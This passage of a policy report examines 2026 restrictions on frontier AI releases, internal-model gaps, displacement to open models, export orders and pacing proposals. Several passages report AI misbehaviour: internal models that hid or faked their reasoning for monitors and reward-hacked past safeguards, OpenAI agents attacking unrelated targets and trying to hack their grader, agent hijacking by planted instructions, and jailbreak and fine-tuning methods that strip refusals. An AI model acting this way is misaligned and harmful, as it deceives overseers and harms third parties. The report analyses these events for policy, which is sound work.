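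This explanation fits the public record well. METR saw much more, including evidence about the causes, but Anthropic's redactions keep readers from checking which explanation fits that evidence better.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much help researchers would need to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the improvement in methods grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Because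 good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's final estimate is about ten times as fast, though this is very uncertain.

Anthropic staff informally gave METR a similar estimate, saying that internal models speed them up about twelvefold. The gap between internal and public models accounts for only part of that speedup, since an outsider with Fable 5.2 also works faster than they would without it.

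The AI Futures scenario forecasts how much more valuable the gap might become. The table shows how fast each group does software research, as a multiple of the normal pace.

| Date in the forecast | Insiders | Outsiders three months behind | Outsiders six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | about 2 times | about 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
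| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With the same three-month lag, outsiders are forecast to fall from 71% of insiders' speed in June 2028 to 11% in February 2029 and 5% in May. The lagged figures in the first row are rough guesses, and the percentages would fall much more slowly if progress accelerates less than it does in the model. The forecast explains why some people who see little harm in today's lag would oppose the same lag in three years.

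The lag could also grow. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the leading companies to lose interest in selling their best models. To release a model, a company has to build classifiers, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners and train the model for tasks like making slides, all of which takes effort away from research. New models that replace workers could also provoke the public or the government. Patel thinks a company that expects to reach superintelligence first would see little reason to take on this work and risk for present sales.

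So far, competition has limited the gap between internal and public models. All three leading American companies had public models at or near this level by December. Companies also need customers to pay for their computing power. But a company far ahead of its rivals would feel less pressure to release its best models, and Patel's prediction is mainly about such a company.

### Release first, research afterwards

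Brinton and Patel both propose rules that would make internal research depend on public release. Brinton's rule would let companies use only publicly released models for internal AI research. Brinton doesn't expect this to slow development enough by itself, but sees it as a clear rule that would not badly hurt companies' revenue or make the United States lose its lead over China.

Patel's rule, published on 2 December, is stricter. It builds on Dario Amodei's idea of a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop a better one. Patel would require all companies in the industry to make a model available to the public for at least 90 days before using it to help build its successor. He hopes the rule would help developers find and correct alignment problems, alert the public and governments, and keep one company from gaining too much power.

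Patel thinks companies should build classifiers and monitoring after they train a model and before they release it. The public version could also refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it for that purpose during the wait. In his example, Anthropic could use Mythos for its own AI research only if Fable had also been released.

The effect would be large. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so Anthropic could not have used it to build a successor until 7 September, or 26 September if the days offline did not count. Anthropic would probably have released it sooner to start the clock, as Patel intends. At METR's recent rate of progress, a 90-day wait amounts to about seven points. The present gap would be reversed for model development, since the public could use newer models than developers could use to build the next ones.

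A regulator would have to decide what counts as a new model. METR's chart shows several internal versions within seven months, some of them apparently variants of one another. If every variant restarted the waiting period, ordinary improvements would stop for months at a time, but exempting variants would let a company avoid the wait by calling a much stronger model an update.

It would also need to define public release. A company could start the clock with a version that is very expensive or blocks most difficult requests. Fable 5 would presumably have qualified at launch, when it blocked even basic questions about biology.

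### Whether unsafe for the public means unsafe for research

Patel's main premise is that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous as an AI researcher. Whether that is true depends on why the company considers the model dangerous. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because strangers could use it to break into computers. Anthropic's employees are a far smaller group, and the company knows who they are and can record everything they ask. A model that will write an exploit for anyone who asks may still be a safe research assistant if nobody asks it for exploits, so the premise was a poor fit for Mythos Preview.

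The premise is much more convincing when the company doesn't trust the model itself. A model that deceives its monitors or breaks out of tests is dangerous wherever it runs, but inside the company it is close to the training data and computers that will produce its successor. An example came in July, during hacking tests at OpenAI. dprkay links to a report about a breach of OpenAI's own research infrastructure that occurred during those tests, three days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

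Patel also claims that the problems a company must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before letting a model build its successor. This is true of detecting a model that hides what it is doing, but not of telling a vaccine researcher from a terrorist, which is one of the hardest problems for a public release and barely arises with a company's own staff.

The arguments about monitoring are more evenly balanced. Patel argues that monitors that miss a user building a bioweapon would also miss a group of AI agents sabotaging the next model's training. Internal monitoring is easier in some ways, though, because a company can tolerate false alarms that would drive away customers, and it can cut a model off from the internet. But agents doing AI research need broad access to code, possibly including the code that monitors them.

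The companies may also not be using available protections. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If they are right, companies could make internal use much safer than public use but often don't.

Another disadvantage of public release is that some of its effects are permanent. Anthropic showed in June that it can switch off a hosted model for everyone. But it can't take back the exploits people have written with the model, what they have learned about a pathogen, or the answers a rival has saved for distillation. A mistake in internal use is easier to undo if the company notices it, because it can delete the successor model and train another. If nobody notices, each new model may inherit the problem, and the company will eventually release one that has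 it. The permanence of release is therefore a good reason to wait if the concern is misuse, but a much weaker one if the concern is that a misaligned model will shape its successors.

The rule could also weaken safeguards against misuse. Each week a company spent improving a classifier would delay its research by a week, so in a close race it would be tempted to release the model too early. Patel's rule would therefore need a separate standard for public models' safeguards. If no classifier could guard a model's biological knowledge well enough, the two requirements together would forbid using that model for AI research. Patel would probably welcome that result, since he regards AI research as the most dangerous use of a model.

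### The staff debate about internal-only models

In November this question became urgent for the companies. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources familiar with the debates said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

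The sources gave two technical reasons. In reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards. The most advanced models had also shown signs of hiding their reasoning or writing a false version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. People also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

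These sources were anonymous and may have been more worried than their colleagues, so the report doesn't show how common such views are. But in their replies, neither company denied the main claims. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility covers training and its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security, and might slow down or hold back even when this was costly.

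In its answer, Anthropic agrees with *Beware delaying public deployment* that internal use needs its own limits. That doesn't mean the company should release the models. If a model is hard to control even in tests, the sources' account is a stronger reason to restrict its use everywhere, and perhaps not to train the next one, than to release it to the public. For such a model, Patel's rule would be useful mainly for stopping the company from using it to build a successor.

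Outsiders could still get some of the benefits if companies kept these models internal. According to Mills, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. Anyone can read a proof without having the model that found it. Some people suggest that companies could also offer products for science or business built on their internal models, much as Anthropic already uses Mythos 5 to scan customers' code. But such products would leave the companies to decide which problems their best models work on, and would not reduce the risks of internal use.

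### Showing the gap without releasing the model

One argument for releasing models is that the public and governments need to know what the best ones can do. METR's study shows that companies can share some of this information while keeping the models private. Its chart gives scores for unreleased models under names like "Model 4", and Brinton could estimate the gap from those scores.

A company could publish the benchmark score of its best internal model every month. That would reveal far less about its methods than the evidence Anthropic redacted, and it would warn governments early if the gap began to widen. Outsiders would learn much less than they would from a release, because a benchmark score can't show how millions of people would use a model or what they would discover about it. Outsiders would also have to trust the company's figures unless an evaluator like METR could check them.

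## Where excluded users go and what safeguards they find

Outsiders who can't use a company's best model rarely give up AI. Many turn to another model, which may have weaker safeguards or none. If restriction comes without a monitored alternative, Gomes expects people to use forbidden tools informally, countries to depend more on foreign cloud services, and demand to move to providers outside Western regulation. Each of these shifts would make AI use harder to audit.

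Gomes cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. People do get around bans, but these were employers' bans on tools that anyone could open in a browser, which are much easier to evade than Anthropic's restriction of access to selected partners.

Moving users to another model adds risk only if that model is capable enough to do harm, users switch to it because of the restriction, and its controls are weaker. The first condition increasingly holds in cybersecurity, where open models trail closed ones by only months. Nobody has published a good estimate of that lag for biology. The other two conditions are easier to test against the events of 2026.

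### Where Fable's users went in June

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 for 19 days, its users immediately needed an alternative. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 of them through their public pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can label pull requests with the model that helped write them. While Fable 5 was available, 82% of the group's labelled pull requests named it. During the suspension, 75% named Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, so most of this work stayed with the same company and under the same monitoring.

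The labels cover only Claude models, so a developer who moved to a Chinese model would have dropped out of these percentages. But the group had little reason to leave, since Hua found no significant change in how much of their work was accepted by projects. Even after Fable 5 came back, only 27% of their labelled pull requests carried its label, though it had returned with a stricter classifier.

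A blog post, *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), reaches a different conclusion using traffic data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from dozens of companies. It argues that Z.ai, which released its model GLM-5.2 four days after the withdrawal, took most of the share Anthropic lost. The table groups the post's figures, which are shares of the text customers sent to models.

| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
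|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| DeepSeek, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Tencent | 66.8% | 67.6% | 62.5% | 59.1% |
| OpenAI and Google | 13.9% | 11.6% | 12.0% | 11.8% |

Z.ai may instead have taken most of its new traffic from other Chinese companies, which would fit these figures better. Its four Chinese competitors lost 8.5 percentage points after the withdrawal, while Anthropic lost 3.1. The five Chinese companies together held about two-thirds of the traffic before, during and after the week of the withdrawal. The whole market was also growing, and Anthropic handled about 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from roughly 4.6 trillion in the week before it released Fable 5.

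The daily figures help separate the effect of Fable 5's withdrawal from that of GLM-5.2's launch. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day on the marketplace. On Monday 15 June, with Fable 5 gone and GLM-5.2 not yet announced, it handled only 50 billion. The next day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, and traffic to GLM-5.1 more than quadrupled. One Monday is a small sample, and GLM-5.1 was a poor substitute for Fable 5. Still, customers seem to have responded to the launch of GLM-5.2 rather than the loss of Fable 5.

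### Price or access

Chinese models were already popular on OpenRouter before June. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was their 30th in a row with the highest combined volume, so the run began around the start of May. Before the June withdrawals, the investor Tunguz had put open models at 69% of the traffic he could classify. OpenRouter's own figure for November was 73–78%, so most of the rise in open models' share probably came before the withdrawals, although the two counts may not use the same method.

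Price explains much of this. SBS Star's *“Don't Sell!” As U.S. Blocks Claude, Chinese AI Sweeps the Market* compares DeepSeek V4 Pro, at $0.87 per million output tokens, with Fable 5, at $50. The difference matters more as customers hand work to AI agents, which reread their instructions and files at every step. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), agents' share of traffic rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Customers still spent nearly three-quarters of their money on closed models, which suggests they send bulk work to cheap models and pay for closed ones when they need them.

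Forkast argued in July that tighter access to American models was pushing the market towards Chinese models that were available and cheaper. Both access and price can contribute to this shift, but these figures clearly support only the effect of price. A longer or wider withdrawal might have had a larger effect, since customers could still buy Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in June.

Scientists' choices also give little sign that exclusion drives people to open models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined which models researchers chose for their papers. Chinese models made up 61% of open-weight choices in 2026. Researchers at Chinese institutions, who can't officially buy Anthropic's services, chose Chinese open models far more often than others did. If they were looking for any model they could download, they might also have chosen other countries' open models more often, but they did not.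 Familiarity and local support may matter more than exclusion.

None of these sources can count people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, so displaced users who do this would be the hardest to observe. The clearest cases of users switching models because of a restriction come from refusals and bans. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 for its investigation, and the state-sponsored hackers Bianco describes switched to models they ran themselves. Both needed help with the very task the provider would not allow, whereas someone who only loses access to the best programming model can usually make do with the second best.

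### How the safeguards compare

In 2025 CAISI compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that turn an agent away from its user's task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away their users' passwords.

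The difference has since become less uniform. CAISI could not hijack the Chinese model GLM-5.2 with any of the publicly known attacks it tried. When testers adapted their attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open models but not as long as American closed ones. The security company F5 scores models on how well they resist jailbreaks and planted instructions. In July it gave Claude Sonnet 5 a score of 93, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 81, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 74 and GLM-5.2 47. Both results for GLM-5.2 are possible because a model can resist hijacking by outsiders and still help its own user do harm. F5 sells AI security products, so its index deserves less weight than the government's tests.

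More capable open models do not necessarily refuse more. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

All of these tests use open models as their developers published them, which makes the models look safer than they are, because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who did this to one of Meta's large models for less than $200. Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness if their developers let customers fine-tune them. Other researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for under 20 cents. But OpenAI can close a customer's account if it notices them doing this, whereas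 Meta can do nothing about a copy on somebody else's computer.

The third condition clearly holds for someone who downloads a model to misuse it. It holds less clearly for a business that buys an open model from a cloud provider, because the provider can add its own filters and keep records.

### Does displacement make misuse worse?

Suppose a misuser could do 100 units of harm with a frontier model without safeguards and 40 with an unguarded open model. The frontier model's safeguards stop 90% of misusers. If the company sells the model to everyone, the average harm per misuser appears to be 10 units. If it withholds the model and half of the misusers switch to the open one, the average is 20, so restriction seems to have doubled the harm.

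But this comparison assumes that the misusers stopped by the safeguards give up. If half of them switch too, general sale leads to an average of 28 units (10 from those who get past the safeguards and 18 from those who switch), compared with 20 under restriction. If misusers are equally likely to switch in both cases, restriction can do more direct harm only if the open model is more dangerous than the frontier model would be without safeguards. The numbers are invented, but this result doesn't depend on them. It considerably weakens the displacement argument as it applies to deliberate misuse, because good safeguards displace misusers just as a restriction does.

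Restriction can leave the provider unable to see attempted misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using its programming agent to spy on about thirty organisations. The operators had persuaded the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Because the group used a monitored service, Anthropic could discover the campaign, and other defenders learned how it worked. With a private copy of an open model, the group might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Even with monitoring, it broke into a few of its targets before it was detected.

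Switching can also harm legitimate users, whom the restriction was never meant to stop. A company that moves its agents to a more easily hijacked model may have its passwords and data stolen. This risk exists even if the number of people misusing AI does not rise.

### What the June order did to allies

The 12 June order was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it needs an export licence. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, legal commentators knew of no earlier case in which the United States had enforced export controls against the use of a running model. Earlier controls had covered chip shipments or transfers of model weights.

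At first, the letter made no exception for allies. In that respect it was stricter than the Biden administration's framework of January 2025, which controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models but gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration had rescinded that framework before its main obligations took effect.

Americans also lost access to the models for the first two weeks. On 26 June a second letter let approved American institutions and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, which left allies worse off. Woodward and Rogoyski report that businesses and governments in allied countries had received no warning and had no contractual remedy. Some businesses had to stop mid-task. The immediate damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days.

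The order did more political than economic damage because it showed everybody a dependence that had been theoretical. President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. European leaders met Anthropic's chief executive and other AI companies at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI describes the meeting as inconclusive. In September the White House again showed how much depended on its consent when it asked American companies to keep new models from Britain's testers.

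Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite being a longtime US ally. Woodward and Rogoyski think promises about AI will be even less credible because the models belong to private companies, which also have duties to shareholders and creditors.

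The American government seems to share this worry about its own work. Commey notes that US agencies must make sure no vendor can unilaterally disable or substantially change their mission systems. Allied governments that rent American models have no such assurance.

### What governments did about it

European and British plans for more independence gained support in June. The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, including a proposed law to expand the infrastructure for frontier AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". The order gave supporters of these plans a good example, though it can hardly have caused them, since plans of this size take more than a few days to prepare.

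Few countries can train a leading model themselves. The cost of doing so has been growing by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to run models on computers they control, share resources with neighbours, negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models in reserve. Like Saxe, they also recommend basic security work.

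The best open models to keep as a backup are Chinese. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, China secured an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered there. The Stimson Center had warned in June that countries afraid of losing American AI would probably turn to China.

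That may replace one dependence with another. At the same conference, President Xi urged his audience to encourage open source but also warned about AI's rapid advance. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) suggests that Beijing may now need to limit open releases. Commey points out that China could not take back the weights other countries already hold. Those weights would remain useful, but they would become outdated within months if no new ones followed.

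### Who ends up with the power

The objection that restriction concentrates power predates all of these models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, opposed proposals to license the development of advanced AI. He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, so a licensing system would give the public only a narrow service while a few companies kept the full model. Those companies could use it to build better models and pull further ahead. Everyone who wanted power would then try to steal the model, train their own or get a job at a company that had it. Howard expected this large imbalance of power to end in violence or the subjection of whole societies.

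AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) made a milder version of the argument, warning of a "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies rent essential tools from a few companies. In 2026 the Stimson Center also worried that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies that displease them. That worry had some basis, because the Defense Department had been in a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk. But Amazon's report of a jailbreak gave officials a separate reason to act in June, and the public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

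Howard was right that insiders would use their best models to build the next ones. The extreme concentration he feared has not happened, as several American companies compete closely and Chinese developers publish strong models. This doesn't refute him, since no government adopted the licensing system he warned against.

The main reply, from Toh and Jain, is that a company hosting a model can watch for abuse, limit or ban users, repair safeguards and shut the model down. It can do none of this with copies that it lets people download. Safety tests also lose much of their value, because others can alter the model and share untested versions. AI Frontiers welcomes the roughly 160,000 variants of Qwen that developers had shared by August 2025 as a sign of experimentation. For Toh and Jain, having so many variants also means that a model's creator no longer knows what safeguards they have.

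AI Frontiers acknowledged that a developer can't withdraw an open model, but considered this acceptable because even the best models offered "bad actors only negligible advantages". Anthropic detected the spying campaign within weeks of that article, and Mythos Preview followed seven months later. The argument about power still stands, but the risk of misuse it has to outweigh is now much larger.

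Open weights also spread power less widely than their supporters hope. Gomes, who favours them, cites a finding that only 30 countries host public cloud services with the chips that AI normally needs. A ministry without such chips can download Kimi K3 but may still have to rent a foreign company's computers to run it. Smaller models avoid this problem but would not let a country keep up with the frontier.

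### Tiers, published rules and monitored alternatives

Toh and Jain propose to match access to capability, with an independent body assigning each AI system to one of three tiers.

| Tier | Intended users | Conditions of access | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Learning | Students, teachers and the public | Open to anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| AI for Exploration | Researchers, developers and businesses | Registration, with stricter checks for stronger models | Open or restricted |
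| Full-Scale Frontier AI | Vetted organisations | Recorded use that the provider can end | Not downloadable |

The body would assign each system the highest tier indicated by any of its capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose or safety record. This would take the decision away from companies with a financial interest and keep weaker models open. But systems that work for long periods with authority to act for the user would move towards the top tier even if their capability alone did not put them there. These include many of the programming agents that businesses can now buy freely. The scheme could not recall Kimi K3 and, if applied strictly, could exclude far more people than today's restrictions do and give them a new reason to switch.

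Kembery and Reed want companies to publish their procedures, which would make decisions predictable while leaving them with the companies. Each company would test what a model can do under each kind of access and assess the risk from each group of users, then commit to its conditions. Under such a policy, Anthropic would have had to explain in April what it needed to see before releasing a Mythos-class model to the public, and a rejected applicant could have checked the decision against the published conditions.

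A company's policy can't bind a government, though, and the June withdrawal came from a government. RUSI therefore asks for published criteria and some recourse for those who lose access. It contrasts the American executive order, whose threshold is classified, with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when officials may demand access to a model. But Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, told Axios that companies might game the benchmarks on which such rules depend.

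Gomes would address displacement by giving excluded users a monitored service they can afford. The OpenRouter figures suggest that price is at least as important as permission. A university that uses DeepSeek because it costs a fiftieth as much will not return to an American provider just because the university becomes eligible for a vetted programme. Gomes accepts that people who want to avoid oversight would not use the monitored service however low the price.

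For them, and for open models in general, Gomes suggests hardware controls. Chips could prove what software they are running and limit any large job that lacks approval, which would restore some oversight after a developer has published the weights. Existing chips without these controls would stay in use for years, and every major chipmaker, including China's, would have to take part. Howard had already objected to this idea in 2023, because people can link gaming computers to train a model, so complete enforcement would mean policing what individuals do with their own machines. A scheme that covered only data centres would avoid most of that intrusion but miss the smaller models that people can run at home.

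## Whether restrictions slow AI progress itself

Progress in AI can mean more capable models, better knowledge of how to keep models safe, or useful applications such as new drugs and repaired software. A restriction can slow one of these without slowing the others. Some people support pacing because they hope to slow capability gains while safety research continues at full speed.

| What the restriction limits | Model capability | Safety research | Useful applications |
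|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access to a finished model | No direct effect, since staff keep working on the next one | Slows outsiders | Delays users who need that model |
| Internal use of a model for AI research | Slows work on the next model | Continues if the rule exempts it | Delays uses that need later models |
| Training of the next model | Delays that model | Gains time with existing models | Delays uses that need later models |

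Restrictions can also affect progress indirectly. A company that sells less may have less money for chips, and a rival can't learn from a model it can't buy.

### Capability in the year of restricted releases

Capability grew quickly in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. They tested public models, so the models customers could buy were improving at this pace despite the year's restrictions.

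The growth was uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also had models design new AI evaluations, a task that takes judgement, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing evaluations is part of safety research, so AI may currently speed up capability research more than safety research.

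Another measure is the loss from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word fragment in a text. The loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In November OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

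Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Broader measures don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this is because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, which a test of raw prediction doesn't measure. This is still a hypothesis, so the sevenfold figure should not be read as a sevenfold increase in the growth of ability.

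Release limits clearly did not stop development. They probably didn't cause the acceleration either, since it began before Anthropic announced its restriction of Mythos Preview in April. Mowshowitz notes that the break in OpenAI's figures came in February and that METR dates Anthropic's speed-up from about October 2025. Progress might have been even faster in 2026 if every model had been on open sale, but nobody can observe that.

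### Competition and revenue

Aaron Levie argues that AI companies drive progress by overtaking one another, which is one reason to expect restrictions to slow it. Another is that sales help pay for the computing power that trains the next model. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios in June that government-controlled delays were "hugely bearish" for investors. If investors value AI companies less, the companies can raise less money for chips.

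On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also announced a delay in training its next model. Its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's share price is weak evidence, and investors may have expected the pause to be short, but the rise suggests that they did not expect a brief delay to ruin the business. Anthropic could still sell Fable 5.2 during the pause.

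Competition also continues when models are not on sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which hardly anyone could buy. OpenAI must have been developing GPT-5.5 long before that, but it had strong reason to respond to a rival's announcement, not only to a product on sale.

Restriction might speed up the leading company in some ways, because computing power that customers would have used becomes available for research and staff spend less time preparing products. Meanwhile, followers lose a model they could have distilled or used for their own research. A short release limit could therefore raise or lower the overall pace, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't show which. A limit lasting years would be more likely to slow everyone, because a company can't keep buying chips for models it never sells.

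### Delayed applications

The cost of waiting for a better model depends on how much the model helps. Suppose a task goes g times as fast with the new model, and a team waits w weeks for it while working in the old way. The team then finishes later than it would have with immediate access, by

w × (1 − 1/g) weeks.

If the model makes work 25% faster, a ten-week wait costs two weeks. If it makes work ten times as fast, the same wait costs nine. (The formula assumes that the task is long enough to outlast the wait.)

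Most ordinary users in 2026 were probably closer to the first case. The programmers Hua followed had about as much of their work accepted during Fable 5's 19-day suspension as before it, so there is little sign that losing the best model delayed their projects. For software security, the best evidence is Mosk's estimate of how many more flaws firms with early access disclosed. Firms without access may have left similar flaws in place for months.

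The largest delays could be in medicine. Anthropic reports that the model sped up parts of its own drug design tenfold. If an outside team could have had the same speed-up, three months without the model would have delayed that part of the team's work by 2.7 months. A drug that enters trials 2.7 months late will usually reach patients about that much later, unless something else, such as a shortage of trial sites, would have delayed it anyway.

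This calculation relies heavily on a company's account of its own staff, and it covers only some steps in a process that takes years. There is no public record of a restriction delaying a particular treatment, but that is not very reassuring, because a treatment delayed in 2026 would not have reached patients by now anyway.

Some people who want to slow AI development take the harm from delay seriously. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, each month of general delay would lead to a great many deaths, and the case for pacing has to be that it reduces risk enough to outweigh them.

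### Amodei's case for pacing

Amodei published that essay in September and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

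He did not support the pause others called for in 2023, because he thought researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period could barely act by themselves or deceive anyone, so studying them to learn about the risks of later models would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Today's models do show such behaviour. He believes that one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent them on alignment.

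Under his plan, companies would first admit embedded evaluators. Democratic governments and their AI companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the heads of several rival companies endorsed the essay within hours, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented.

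The follow-up on 30 November proposed legislation. Besides embedded evaluators, Amodei wants companies to assess a frontier model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, and he wants outsiders to test it. He also wants government to be able to block training as well as release if a model's capability passes a threshold without matching gains in safety. His most novel proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a company finishes a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve future ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.

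Anthropic has voluntarily begun a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research, although its safety and security teams may use it immediately. Amodei said the period could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, in addition to the dozens already moved. The reassignment could help safety research more than the 14-day wait.

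The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei says the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment, and that no security incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that he may extend the delay if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

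Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Embedded evaluators could check this, which is one reason Amodei puts them first in his plan.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes the more basic complaint that Anthropic tries to stay at the front so that other companies will copy its safety practices, but this also pushes them to build more powerful AI sooner. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field but thinks the company's example has been worth it.

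### How much time the measures would gain

Research continues during a waiting period because staff keep using the previous model. The formula for delayed applications also works here, with g as the speed-up that the new model gives to AI research. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) generously assumes that all progress stops during each 14-day wait. With six more generations before AI escapes human control, the waits would gain 84 days. If research continued during the waits and each new model made it 1.5 times as fast, they would gain only 28 days.

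The formula also shows why the rule might work better later. A 60-day wait causes almost no delay if the new model barely helps with research, but it sets progress back 54 days if the model makes research ten times faster. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The comparison is reasonable, since the wait slows progress more as AI does more of the research.

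Forecasters have put these measures into a fuller model of how AI might speed up its own development. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports results from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that built the model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to forecast further ahead, to superintelligence.

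| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months, for 60–90 days | 3.5–5 months, for 60–90 days | 126 days |

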